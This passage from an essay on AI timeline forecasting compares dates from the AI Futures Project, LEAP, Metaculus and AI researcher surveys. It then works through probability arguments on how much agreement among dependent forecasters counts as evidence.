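Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. However, the same three people chose the inputs for every method and knew what the other methods had produced. Their own forecasts in August, which also allowed for considerations outside the model, were much less alike:

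| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These colleagues share a model and discuss the same evidence, yet the dates by which they see a 90% chance of automated coding differ by up to forty years. They agree that it could come very soon, but disagree about how long it might take if it doesn't.

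### Back to 2027

During 2025, the team moved its forecast dates one to two years later. By August 2026 it had moved them slightly earlier, and it judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts much earlier.

The main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold speedup in employees' work, because research depends on computing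 power as well as labour.

The new forecasts concern a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a more advanced target than the Automated Coder. A company would rather rely entirely on such AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The team estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
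| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed from each step in AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the team's own model that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |

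The last method gives the earliest date partly because it allows for AI speeding up research further before the target is reached. The date moved later when the team also required the model to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

All the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

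A change this large needs strong evidence, and METR's estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in multiplicative terms, it contributes a factor of between about 1.2 (1.3^0.8) and 2.4 (3^0.8). The low end is no higher than the figure the team used for May, and would give much less reason to move the dates. Both METR's estimate and the automation figures are based on Anthropic, so anything unusual about that company would affect several of the methods at once.

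The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They call their analysis of why the earlier model failed "highly preliminary" and reached no firm explanation. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies took that advice, there might be no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and its absence would not show whether the forecast had been right.

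## Do the forecasts agree?

The forecasts do not agree on a date. In the last months of 2026, the AI Futures Project expected its Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and Metaculus users expected general AI in 2030, while LEAP's experts had chosen 2050 for AGI that spring. Since 2022, the groups have mostly revised their dates in the same direction, which is often what people mean when they say that the forecasts agree. Members of the same group also disagree with one another.

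### The newest dates side by side

In the table, "middle half" means the period from the date by which a forecast gives a 25% chance to the date by which it gives a 75% chance. The AI researchers answered in October 2023, and their answers may be out of date, since the title of AI Impacts' results for December 2024 includes the words "sooner than we thought". Their middle halves are approximate and draw on 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. The April 2030 median comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The middle half beside it is slightly older, from when the median was November 2030.

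| Group | Asked | Target | Physical work? | Condition | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | No major disruption to science | 2047 | About 2032 to late this century |
| | | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes | None | 2116 | 2080s to well after 2116 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI: at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | No | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
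| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | No | The same | 2047 | |
| Metaculus users | July–October 2026 | Weakly general AI: four tests | No | None | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| | Late 2026 | General AI: four harder tests | Yes, a model car | None | April 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 | |
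| | | All white-collar work | No | The same | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | |

### Why 2047 and 2050 are not close

The AI researchers and LEAP's experts disagree by more than the three years between their medians, because the HLMI question sets a harder target. It covers "all tasks, period", as Mowshowitz stresses, so it includes plumbing and nursing as well as accounting. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and is less strict about price. Machines that met the HLMI definition would almost certainly meet LEAP's too, once they were on sale and the panel had agreed that they qualified. A forecaster who gives HLMI even odds by 2047 should therefore expect LEAP's AGI sooner, and much sooner if robotics is the hard part. LEAP's experts gave a later date, even though they answered two and a half years after the researchers and had seen the progress made in between.

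The condition in LEAP's question makes the difference larger. Panelists gave dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance for any year before 2100 is therefore:

chance by that year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year, if before 2100

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, which is less than even odds. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 50% ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional curve reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between those values, a straight line puts the overall median in about 2057. The same method converts the other two dates:

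| Chance | Date if AGI arrives before 2100 | Date overall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2039 | About 2042 |
| 50% | 2050 | About 2057 |
| 75% | 2065 | About 2091 |

The last date, 2091, is the least reliable because it assumes the probability rises in a straight line from 2065 to 2100. The experts probably put more of the remaining chance early in that period, which would make 2091 too late. The superforecasters' 2047 also represents an overall chance of only 40%, so their date for even odds is later.

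All these conversions are approximate for another reason. The 80% and the conditional dates are medians across the panel, and different people may be in the middle on each question. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Omar | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Petra | 30% | 90% | 27% |
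| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 27%. Petra causes most of this gap, because she doubts AGI will ever arrive but thinks that if it does, it will come soon. Her view is reasonable for someone who thinks today's methods will either succeed quickly or fail. If the panelists who were most confident of AGI also expected it earliest, the same person would give the median answer to both questions and the multiplication would be exact. Real panelists probably tend to follow this pattern, so 2057 is a fair estimate, but only their individual answers could confirm it.

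The HLMI date is conditional too, because it assumes that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who saw a 10% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI would put the overall chance of HLMI by 2047 at 45% rather than 50%, so the overall median would again be later.

We can't tell from these surveys whether LEAP's experts or the AI researchers in ESPAI expect faster progress, because ESPAI's answers depend so heavily on how its questions are worded. LEAP's experts look at least ten years more pessimistic than the researchers in one comparison. But LEAP defines AGI by what it can do in each occupation, which makes its question resemble ESPAI's question about full automation of labor. The researchers' answer to that question was 2116, which makes LEAP's experts look almost sixty years more optimistic, though physical work might account for part of that gap.

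### When different dates are compatible

Forecasters who give different dates do not always disagree. One person could believe both the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 and the researchers' date of 2116, because the first is for a machine that does one job, at a computer, inside the company that built it, and the second is for machines that can do every job, including the hardest.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often confuse: the first system with a given ability, its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and measurable effects on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster than electricity did. ChatGPT had 100 million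 users within two months of its launch, so the delay for AI may be much shorter.

The Metaculus date could also be compatible with LEAP's. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of general AI too strict because it includes robotics, where progress has lagged, and too loose because it does not test whether a system can carry out long projects or have original scientific ideas. A system might therefore pass the exams and build the model car but be unable to do most remote jobs. A forecaster could consistently expect that system in 2030 and LEAP's AGI in 2057, although the 27-year gap would need some explanation.

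Differences in what was being forecast don't explain every disagreement, because some groups gave different dates for nearly the same thing. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. AI progressed in the three years between the two forecasts, but the surveyed researchers would have had to change their minds completely to agree with Lifland and colleagues.

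In a more recent comparison, the AI Futures team gives a 35% to 65% chance that all white-collar work could be automated before 2028, meaning by AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. LEAP's experts gave an overall chance of about 20% that AGI would arrive by 2039, even though LEAP's AGI is a less demanding target. LEAP also requires that the system be for sale and that most of the panel recognise it. Even if those conditions took ten years to meet, a system built before 2028 would meet them before 2039, so LEAP's 20% would still be well below most of the team's range.

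The team published six months after LEAP's experts answered and had new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. LEAP's experts might give earlier dates if the institute asked them again. But even a shift of almost three years, like the recent one on Metaculus, would leave LEAP's overall median in the 2050s.

The groups do agree on the level in a much looser sense. In *AI timelines*, an article for Our World in Data, Roser (2023) combined forecasts from 812 AI experts and 315 Metaculus users with a study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He found "no consensus" but "large agreement in the overall picture", because most people who had studied the question saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years, or by about 2073. Every median in the table above except 2116 is 2073 or earlier. Adamczewski, who pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, got a median of exactly 2073.

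This was worth pointing out in 2023, when many institutions still treated human-level AI as science fiction. But forecasts of 2027 and 2072 both pass the test, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

### Revisions in the same direction

Most published arguments from agreement are about the direction in which forecasts have moved. The first finding 80,000 Hours lists in its review is "Every group shortened their estimates in recent years." Sarma and colleagues go further, treating a shift across "independent methods" as a stronger signal.

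Since 2022, forecasts have moved earlier by thirteen years for HLMI and by about 27 years for general AI on Metaculus. Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing power available for AI with that of the brain, gave a median of around 2050. In a later interview with Wiblin, she expected AI to be better than the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, also gave much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022. These shifts are more significant than their size may suggest, because the passing of time alone pushes a median date later.

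Still, "every group" is an overstatement, because 80,000 Hours gives only one forecast, and so no revision, for one of its five groups, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. LEAP has since provided some evidence about superforecasters, whose ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose about twice as much as the experts' did. In the first wave, the superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome. In the eighth, they most often chose "technology of the century".

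Many people became less impressed by AI even though the panel's average rating rose. Among those who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by as much. Smaller changes also leaned upwards, which contributed to the rise.

Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project have also both changed direction, pushing their dates back during 2025 and bringing them forward in 2026. A reviewer could therefore have reported that the two groups agreed AI was further away than they had thought, or that it was closer, depending on whether the review was written in late 2025 or a year later.

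Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions of human-level AI. But their main figures, the earlier dates for HLMI and FAOL, come from one survey of one pool of researchers. If the news of 2023 made those researchers more optimistic about AI in general, both dates would move earlier. The two shifts show that the change did not depend on the wording of one definition, but they do not come from independent methods.

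### Disagreement inside the groups

The middle halves in the table do not all measure the same thing. LEAP's 2039 and 2065 are the medians of the experts' own 25% and 75% dates, so they show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree. If half the panel moved its dates ten years earlier and half moved them ten years later, the experts would disagree far more, but these figures might barely change. The Metaculus and ESPAI ranges come from blended curves, which include both each person's doubt and the differences between people. This is one reason the HLMI range is so much wider than LEAP's.

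Changes in these ranges can also mislead, because a range usually shrinks when the event seems closer, even if users are no more certain or united. In June 2026 the Metaculus middle half for general AI ran from March 2029 to June 2041, a little over twelve years. By the autumn it covered eight and a half years. But the 75% date was about five and a half times as far away as the 25% date in June and at least six times as far away by the autumn, so relative to the wait, users had become less certain or more divided.

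The AI researchers clearly disagreed in their raw answers, and Katja Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog that "individuals disagreed a lot".

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people in AI safety and neighbouring communities have "coalesced" around three beliefs: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams argues that outsiders should not dismiss these beliefs, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention, but it doesn't show that these pioneers and forecasters agree on a date, because someone can take an early date seriously and still expect a much later one.

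Forecasts can differ even between people who follow the field closely and know each other's arguments. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November 2026 podcast in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

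Erdil traced most of the difference to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed stock of computing power. He thinks the evidence supports only a 10% to 20% chance of this over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. According to Patel, neither man considered this a huge difference, and they agreed that the world needs a plan in either case.

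A simple model shows how this one disagreement could produce most of the gap between their dates. Suppose that such a feedback loop would bring full automation before 2029. Suppose also that both men thought that, without the loop, the chance of full automation would rise evenly from zero at the start of 2029 to 100% thirty years later. These figures are invented. Someone who gave the loop a 20% chance would then reach even odds after 11.25 years, in early 2040:

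0.20 + 0.80 × (11.25 ÷ 30) = 0.50

Someone who gave the loop a 55% chance would have a median before 2029. The two forecasters would disagree only about that probability, but their medians would be more than eleven years apart. In cases like this, comparing medians makes a disagreement look broader than it is.

Erdil has had similar disagreements with closer colleagues. While at the research group Epoch AI, he recorded a discussion with Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question on general AI. According to Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, their dates for key milestones differed "by factors of two or three". A listener's notes, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, put Barnett's median for when annual US economic growth would exceed 5% at 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's at 2055 to 2060. Erdil gave more weight to AI's failures at simple practical tasks, which he thought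 would be harder for AI to master than mathematics or programming.

Erdil's forecast has since moved about fifteen years earlier. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected it to take about 30 years, until around 2055, to automate everything that people can do remotely. His median for full automation is now 2040. Over the same period, Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier, ending close to where they began, so the gap between their forecasts has roughly halved but is still more than a decade.

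## When is agreement among forecasters evidence?

Most groups have moved their dates earlier since 2022, and a few of their median dates are close together. The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on how likely the forecasters would have been to agree if they were wrong. In simple cases, we can use probability theory to calculate that strength exactly.

### Two forecasters who both say yes

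Suppose someone gives even odds that human-level AI will arrive by 2050, then asks two forecasters, Ada and Ben. On questions like this, each says yes 75% of the time when the right answer is yes and 25% of the time when it is no. Ada says yes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by the chance that she would say yes if the right answer is yes, divided by the chance that she would say yes if it is no. That is 75 ÷ 25, or 3, so the odds should now be 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

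Then Ben says yes too. What this adds depends on how he reached his answer:

| How Ben decides | Chance that both say yes if the claim is true | Chance that both say yes if it is false | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| He works alone | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 9 to 1 |
| He copies Ada | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| He copies Ada half the time | 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.656 | 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.156 | 4.2 to 1 |

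In the last row, Ben tosses a coin, copies Ada if it lands heads, and answers on his own if it lands tails. Once Ada has said yes, the probability that Ben also says yes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if it is false. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true after both say yes is 90%, 75% and 81% in the three cases. Ben's yes multiplies the odds by 3 when he works alone but only by 1.4 when he copies half the time, so copying half the time removes most of the evidence his answer adds.

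When Ben works alone, his answer and Ada's are conditionally independent. They still agree about 62% of the time, more often than two coin flips would, because both tend to be right. This kind of agreement is welcome, but agreement that would remain even if the answer were wrong is harmful.

Forecasters who share evidence without copying one another fall between these cases. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which two friends both predict a storm. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and the figures imply that each friend also passes on a report correctly 80% of the time. One friend's prediction raises the chance of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the two saw different weather reports, but only to 76% if they saw the same one.

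A second reader of the same weather report adds some evidence, because her agreement makes it less likely that the first reader misread it. A hundred readers who agreed would leave almost no doubt about what the report predicted. But the chance of a storm still couldn't exceed 80%, because such reports are wrong one time in five. Agreement among forecasters who all rely on METR's time horizons is limited as evidence in the same way.

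This calculation requires knowing who saw which reports. Pilditch and colleagues show that the usual Bayesian method stops helping if the two friends tell a third person, Danny, and only Danny's prediction is known. Danny's prediction should count for more if his friends saw different reports. The model was meant to calculate how much more, but someone has to work that out and enter it by hand. A reader who sees only a published median date has the same difficulty.

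### When 2,778 forecasters count as ten

For dates, a simple model of error is:

forecast = truth + shared bias + individual error

Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2040, and something that every forecaster has read makes them all eight years too late. A forecaster whose own misjudgments make her three years too early would then say 2045. If many forecasters average their dates, their individual errors largely cancel, but the eight years remain because every forecast contains them. Statisticians measure the typical size of an error by its variance, the average of its square. If the individual errors are independent of one another and of the bias, then for n forecasters:

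variance of the average's error = variance of the bias + (variance of individual errors ÷ n)

The bias on any one question is a single unknown number. Its variance measures how large such biases tend to be across questions of that kind.

Since the forecasters all have the same bias, their forecasts differ only because of their individual errors. A narrow spread of dates therefore means that the individual errors are small, but the bias could still be any size. If the bias is typically 5 years and individual errors are typically 15 years, the average of ten forecasts will typically be off by 6.9 years, and the average of 2,778 forecasts, the number of people who took part in ESPAI in 2023, by 5.0. If errors of the same total size were entirely individual, the average of 2,778 forecasts would typically be off by less than four months.

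Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed this kind of loss as a smaller number of independent sources that would be equally informative. The number follows from the model above. Let r be the correlation between two forecasters' errors, which here equals the bias's share of the total variance:

r = variance of the bias ÷ (variance of the bias + variance of individual errors)

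If one forecaster's error has a total variance of 1, the bias contributes r and the individual error 1 − r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of r + (1 − r) ÷ n, whereas the average of m independent forecasts would have 1 ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Actual forecasters | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
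| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

However many people take part in a survey, they count as at most 1 ÷ r independent forecasters, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 forecasters to 2,778 adds the equivalent of less than one independent forecaster. The question in the title of a 1991 note on Clemen and Winkler's formula, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, therefore applies to any large survey.

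The effective number compares a group with one of its members, so it does not measure accuracy. If the individual errors in the example shrank from 15 years to 5, r would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and the effective number would fall from ten to two. The forecasters would agree more closely, but the average of all 2,778 forecasts would still be off by about five years, so a reader would learn no more from it than before.

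Nobody can measure r directly for human-level AI, because that would take many outcomes, but the 2023 survey gives a rough idea of one part of it. The half of the HLMI respondents who gave years produced a combined date of 2040 for even odds, and the half who gave probabilities produced 2057. These dates are 17 years apart, so at least one half was wrong by eight and a half years or more, an error shared by hundreds of people. The middle 70% of answers about even odds ran from 7 to 50 years, which would correspond to individual errors of about 21 years if the answers followed a bell curve. These figures make r about 0.14, so a survey that used only one of the formats would be about as informative as seven independent forecasters. The estimate is crude because the answers are lopsided, a single difference is a poor guide to the usual size of a bias, and the calculation ignores every source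 of shared error except the format.

Under this model, an organiser would do better to spend money on recruiting forecasters from a different background than on inviting more of the same kind. If sixty such forecasters had a bias as large as the researchers' but unrelated to it, averaging the two groups' dates with equal weight would reduce the typical error from 5.0 years to about 3.7. No number of additional researchers could achieve this improvement. The second group would not need to be better at forecasting, as long as its errors had different causes.

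### Condorcet's theorem and its missing condition

The classic argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who in 1785 considered a jury that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that each juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the jurors' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

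If the Condorcet jury theorem applied to 2,778 AI researchers who were each right 60% of the time about whether HLMI would arrive by 2050, their majority would be almost certain to be right. Hardly anyone would believe that, and the faulty assumption is that their judgments are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent as long as voters don't influence one another. Voters who never meet can have the same evidence, training and concepts, any of which can lead them to the same error. Private survey links like ESPAI's can't remove these common causes.

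One way to repair the theorem is to treat the common causes as fixed. For example, the remaining differences among researchers who have all seen the same misleading evidence may well be independent. But this version of the theorem also requires each voter to be right more often than not in every such situation, even when the evidence is misleading. That requirement is implausible, because people are usually wrong in that case.

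A more realistic version lets voters be competent in most situations and incompetent in some. Say that the evidence available to everyone points the right way 80% of the time, and that each forecaster is then right 70% of the time. The other 20% of the time it misleads, and each is right only 30% of the time. A lone forecaster is right 62% of the time overall:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

A majority of eleven forecasters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of an enormous crowd is right 80% of the time. The enormous crowd is almost always right when the shared evidence is good and almost always wrong when it isn't, so the quality of that evidence limits the crowd's accuracy. Adding forecasters still helps, but most of the benefit comes from the first few.

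### Does a follower's opinion count?

Forecasters also learn from one another, and philosophers disagree about whether an opinion adopted from someone else can count as further evidence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson choosing between rival experts should side with the larger camp. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions. Yet someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers, because they would have said the same if he had been wrong.

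A follower's agreement can add nothing even if she doesn't always copy the guru. Suppose she adopts his opinion 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, which leaves them unchanged. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For her opinion to add anything, she must be more likely to agree with the guru when he is right. She could achieve this by investigating separately, or by examining his reasons, looking for objections he missed, and agreeing only after finding that they fail.

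Someone who takes a date from the AI Futures Project because she admires its authors is a non-discriminating reflector. A reader who works through the group's model might have found the omission that the team later corrected, and refused to accept the earlier date. But careful reading exposes only the mistakes that people can recognise today. If the model fails because of something about AI research that nobody yet understands, careful readers will accept it just as careless ones do. Agreement among careful readers is therefore good evidence that the reasoning is sound, but much weaker evidence that the date is right.

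The philosopher David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman relies on a principle that is not true in general. According to Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's 2012 book, *What to Believe Now*, Coady argues that followers may be good at recognising who knows the subject, an ability he calls "meta-expertise". Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that people are warming the planet, their agreement would still be strong evidence, because climate scientists are well placed to judge which colleagues to believe. Alexandra finds this persuasive.

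Coady's point is right, and it is easier to reconcile with Goldman's arithmetic than the dispute suggests. A scientist who is good at choosing whom to follow is more likely to follow someone who is right, so she does discriminate between true and false views. But forecasters can also copy each other's choice of whom to follow. A thousand forecasters who follow one colleague provide a lot of evidence that he is competent if each has separately checked his work, but hardly any if they follow him because he is famous.

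Coady makes a similar defence of rumours, arguing that people filter out implausible stories before repeating them. Alexandra objects that a false story can seem plausible to people who share false beliefs, but accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, for three reasons: the people who hear them are worse off if they believe a false one, several colleagues usually know relevant facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Forecasts of human-level AI meet these conditions poorly, since mistakes have little consequence for decades and nobody has a track record. AI researchers can judge who understands current systems, so their choice of whom to believe is some evidence about the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about dates decades away.

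The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady in 2013 and rejected the general principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing. *Belief Dependence*, by Zach Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question), sets out her argument and replies to it. In its example, a student named Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Lackey would ask whether Chad was "autonomous", meaning that he thought critically about Beth's answer or her reliability before relying on her. In her view, if he was, his agreement supports the answer. If he would have copied anything, his opinion is worthless because he was irrational, which explains the case without a principle about dependence.

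Agreement can be substantial evidence when one person has checked the other's answer. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad catches half her mistakes and never rejects a correct answer. The odds that Beth's answer is right are 5 to 1 before Chad checks it. If he checks it and agrees, they rise to 10 to 1, because his check rules out half the cases in which she was wrong.

Zach Barnett accepts that critical reliance adds support, but he shows that agreement can be worthless even when nobody is irrational. In one of his cases, millions of people judge a chick's sex by the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say the chick is male and Dawn says it is female. The sensible conclusion is that the chick is equally likely to be either sex, because people who apply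 the same method to the same chick without error are bound to agree. The agreement of the millions therefore adds nothing to the judgment of any one of them, even though they are all perfectly rational and may never have heard of one another.

This case matters more for AI forecasts than the guru case does. If a thousand researchers each project recent progress forward without consulting anyone, they could all be autonomous in Lackey's sense, yet their forecasts could together provide little more evidence than one. Barnett tests for this by asking how predictable the agreement was. A second opinion adds nothing if we could have been certain beforehand that it would match the first. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents from the old and new venues gave HLMI dates about three months apart. Anyone who knew the first group's date and expected the second group to think alike could have guessed the second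 date closely, so they would have learned little from it.

A forecaster's answer can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In Barnett's example, Chad repeats Beth's answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he gives the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it contains no information beyond Beth's answer and the die roll. Barnett also imagines Dawn, who asks three friends and adopts the majority's answer. She may be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard all three. Likewise, a Metaculus user who repeats the community prediction adds nothing for someone who has already seen it.

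### Agreement that rules out another explanation

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He suspected that the cause was peculiar to that plant, so he tried pollen from others, which also moved. The motion could still have been a sign of life, so he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. After decades of further experiments, physicists concluded that the motion was caused by the agitation of the liquid's molecules.

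Brown's experiments were far from independent. He used the same liquid and much the same method each time, so a flaw in one would probably have been repeated in the next. But each new experiment addressed a particular doubt. According to Schupbach, a further result strengthens a conclusion if the conclusion leads us to expect that result and a rival explanation leads us to expect a different one. Two sources can therefore be almost identical and still both count as evidence, as long as they differ in a way that tests the rival explanation.

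This test is practical for forecasts because it uses a list of suspicions instead of a correlation that nobody can measure. One suspicion is that LEAP's experts expect AGI by about 2050 because they overrate their own field. If that were the whole explanation, superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI, should give a later date. They gave a slightly earlier one, although in the 2022 tournament they had given later dates than the experts. The agreement is therefore evidence against professional enthusiasm as the explanation. It doesn't rule out that both groups were influenced by the question, which was the same for both, or by news that both had followed.

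Dates around 2050 might also reflect excitement over ChatGPT. That can't be true of Cotra's model, which gave a similar date two years before ChatGPT came out. On this point, her old forecast is more useful than a new survey of another thousand researchers, which could rule out only an unlucky sample. Another possible explanation is that the date depends on how the organisers ask. ESPAI tested this by using two answer formats, and the HLMI date moved by 17 years between them, which supports that explanation.

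Schupbach's test depends on people thinking of the right rival explanations. Brown could change the pollen, but forecasters may share an assumption that nobody has thought to change. This risk is greater with models than with experiments, because a modeller who replaces one unrealistic assumption usually keeps several others. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account for models. The AI Futures team's methods for predicting when its Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive use different measures, but most extend a recent trend. Their agreement makes it less likely that one odd measure produced the date, but it doesn't guard against the possibility that such trends are about to slow down.

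### Pushing the average away from 50%

Organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes "extremize" a group's forecast, which means moving the average further from 50%. They do this because the average can be too close to 50% when each forecaster lacks evidence that others have. If Ada and Ben each start at even odds, find separate evidence and arrive at 75%, their average is 75%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would be at 90%, as the first row of the table about Ada and Ben shows.

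A common way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power:

new odds = (average odds)ᵃ

An exponent a of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An exponent of 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 (75%) into 9 to 1 (90%), which is right if Ada and Ben have separate evidence. If they have both read the same study, the right answer is still 75%, and extremizing makes the forecast overconfident. If Ben copies Ada half the time, the right exponent is about 1.3. Organisers cannot tell from the forecasts which exponent to use, because both forecasts are 75% in every case. On short-range questions, they can find the exponent that would have worked best in the past, but there are no past cases for human-level AI.

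Pushing a combined forecast away from 50% can also mislead when 50% is not the natural starting point. Suppose Ada and Ben both start by giving human-level AI by 2030 a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each then finds separate evidence that triples the odds to 1 to 3, and reports 25%. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the starting odds by nine, which gives 50%. But squaring the reported odds of 1 to 3 gives 1 to 9, which returns the forecast to 10% and cancels the evidence both of them found. To combine the evidence properly, the organisers have to know where the forecasters started and push the forecast away from there.

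Extremizing a whole forecast of dates keeps its median the same and moves the early and late dates closer to it. Vera gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If these figures were a group's average, an exponent of 2 would change the first to about 1% and the last to about 99%. That would be reasonable if the group's members had each found different reasons to expect AI around 2045. If they had all read the same report, a government relying on the result would dismiss an early arrival that the forecasters considered quite possible.

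### The answer that is more popular than expected

Averages and majorities also tend to obscure knowledge that only a few people have. Bownds (2017), in *Wiser than than the crowd*, relays a summary's claim that the wisdom of crowds is biased against recent knowledge that is not yet widely shared. To correct for this, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted.

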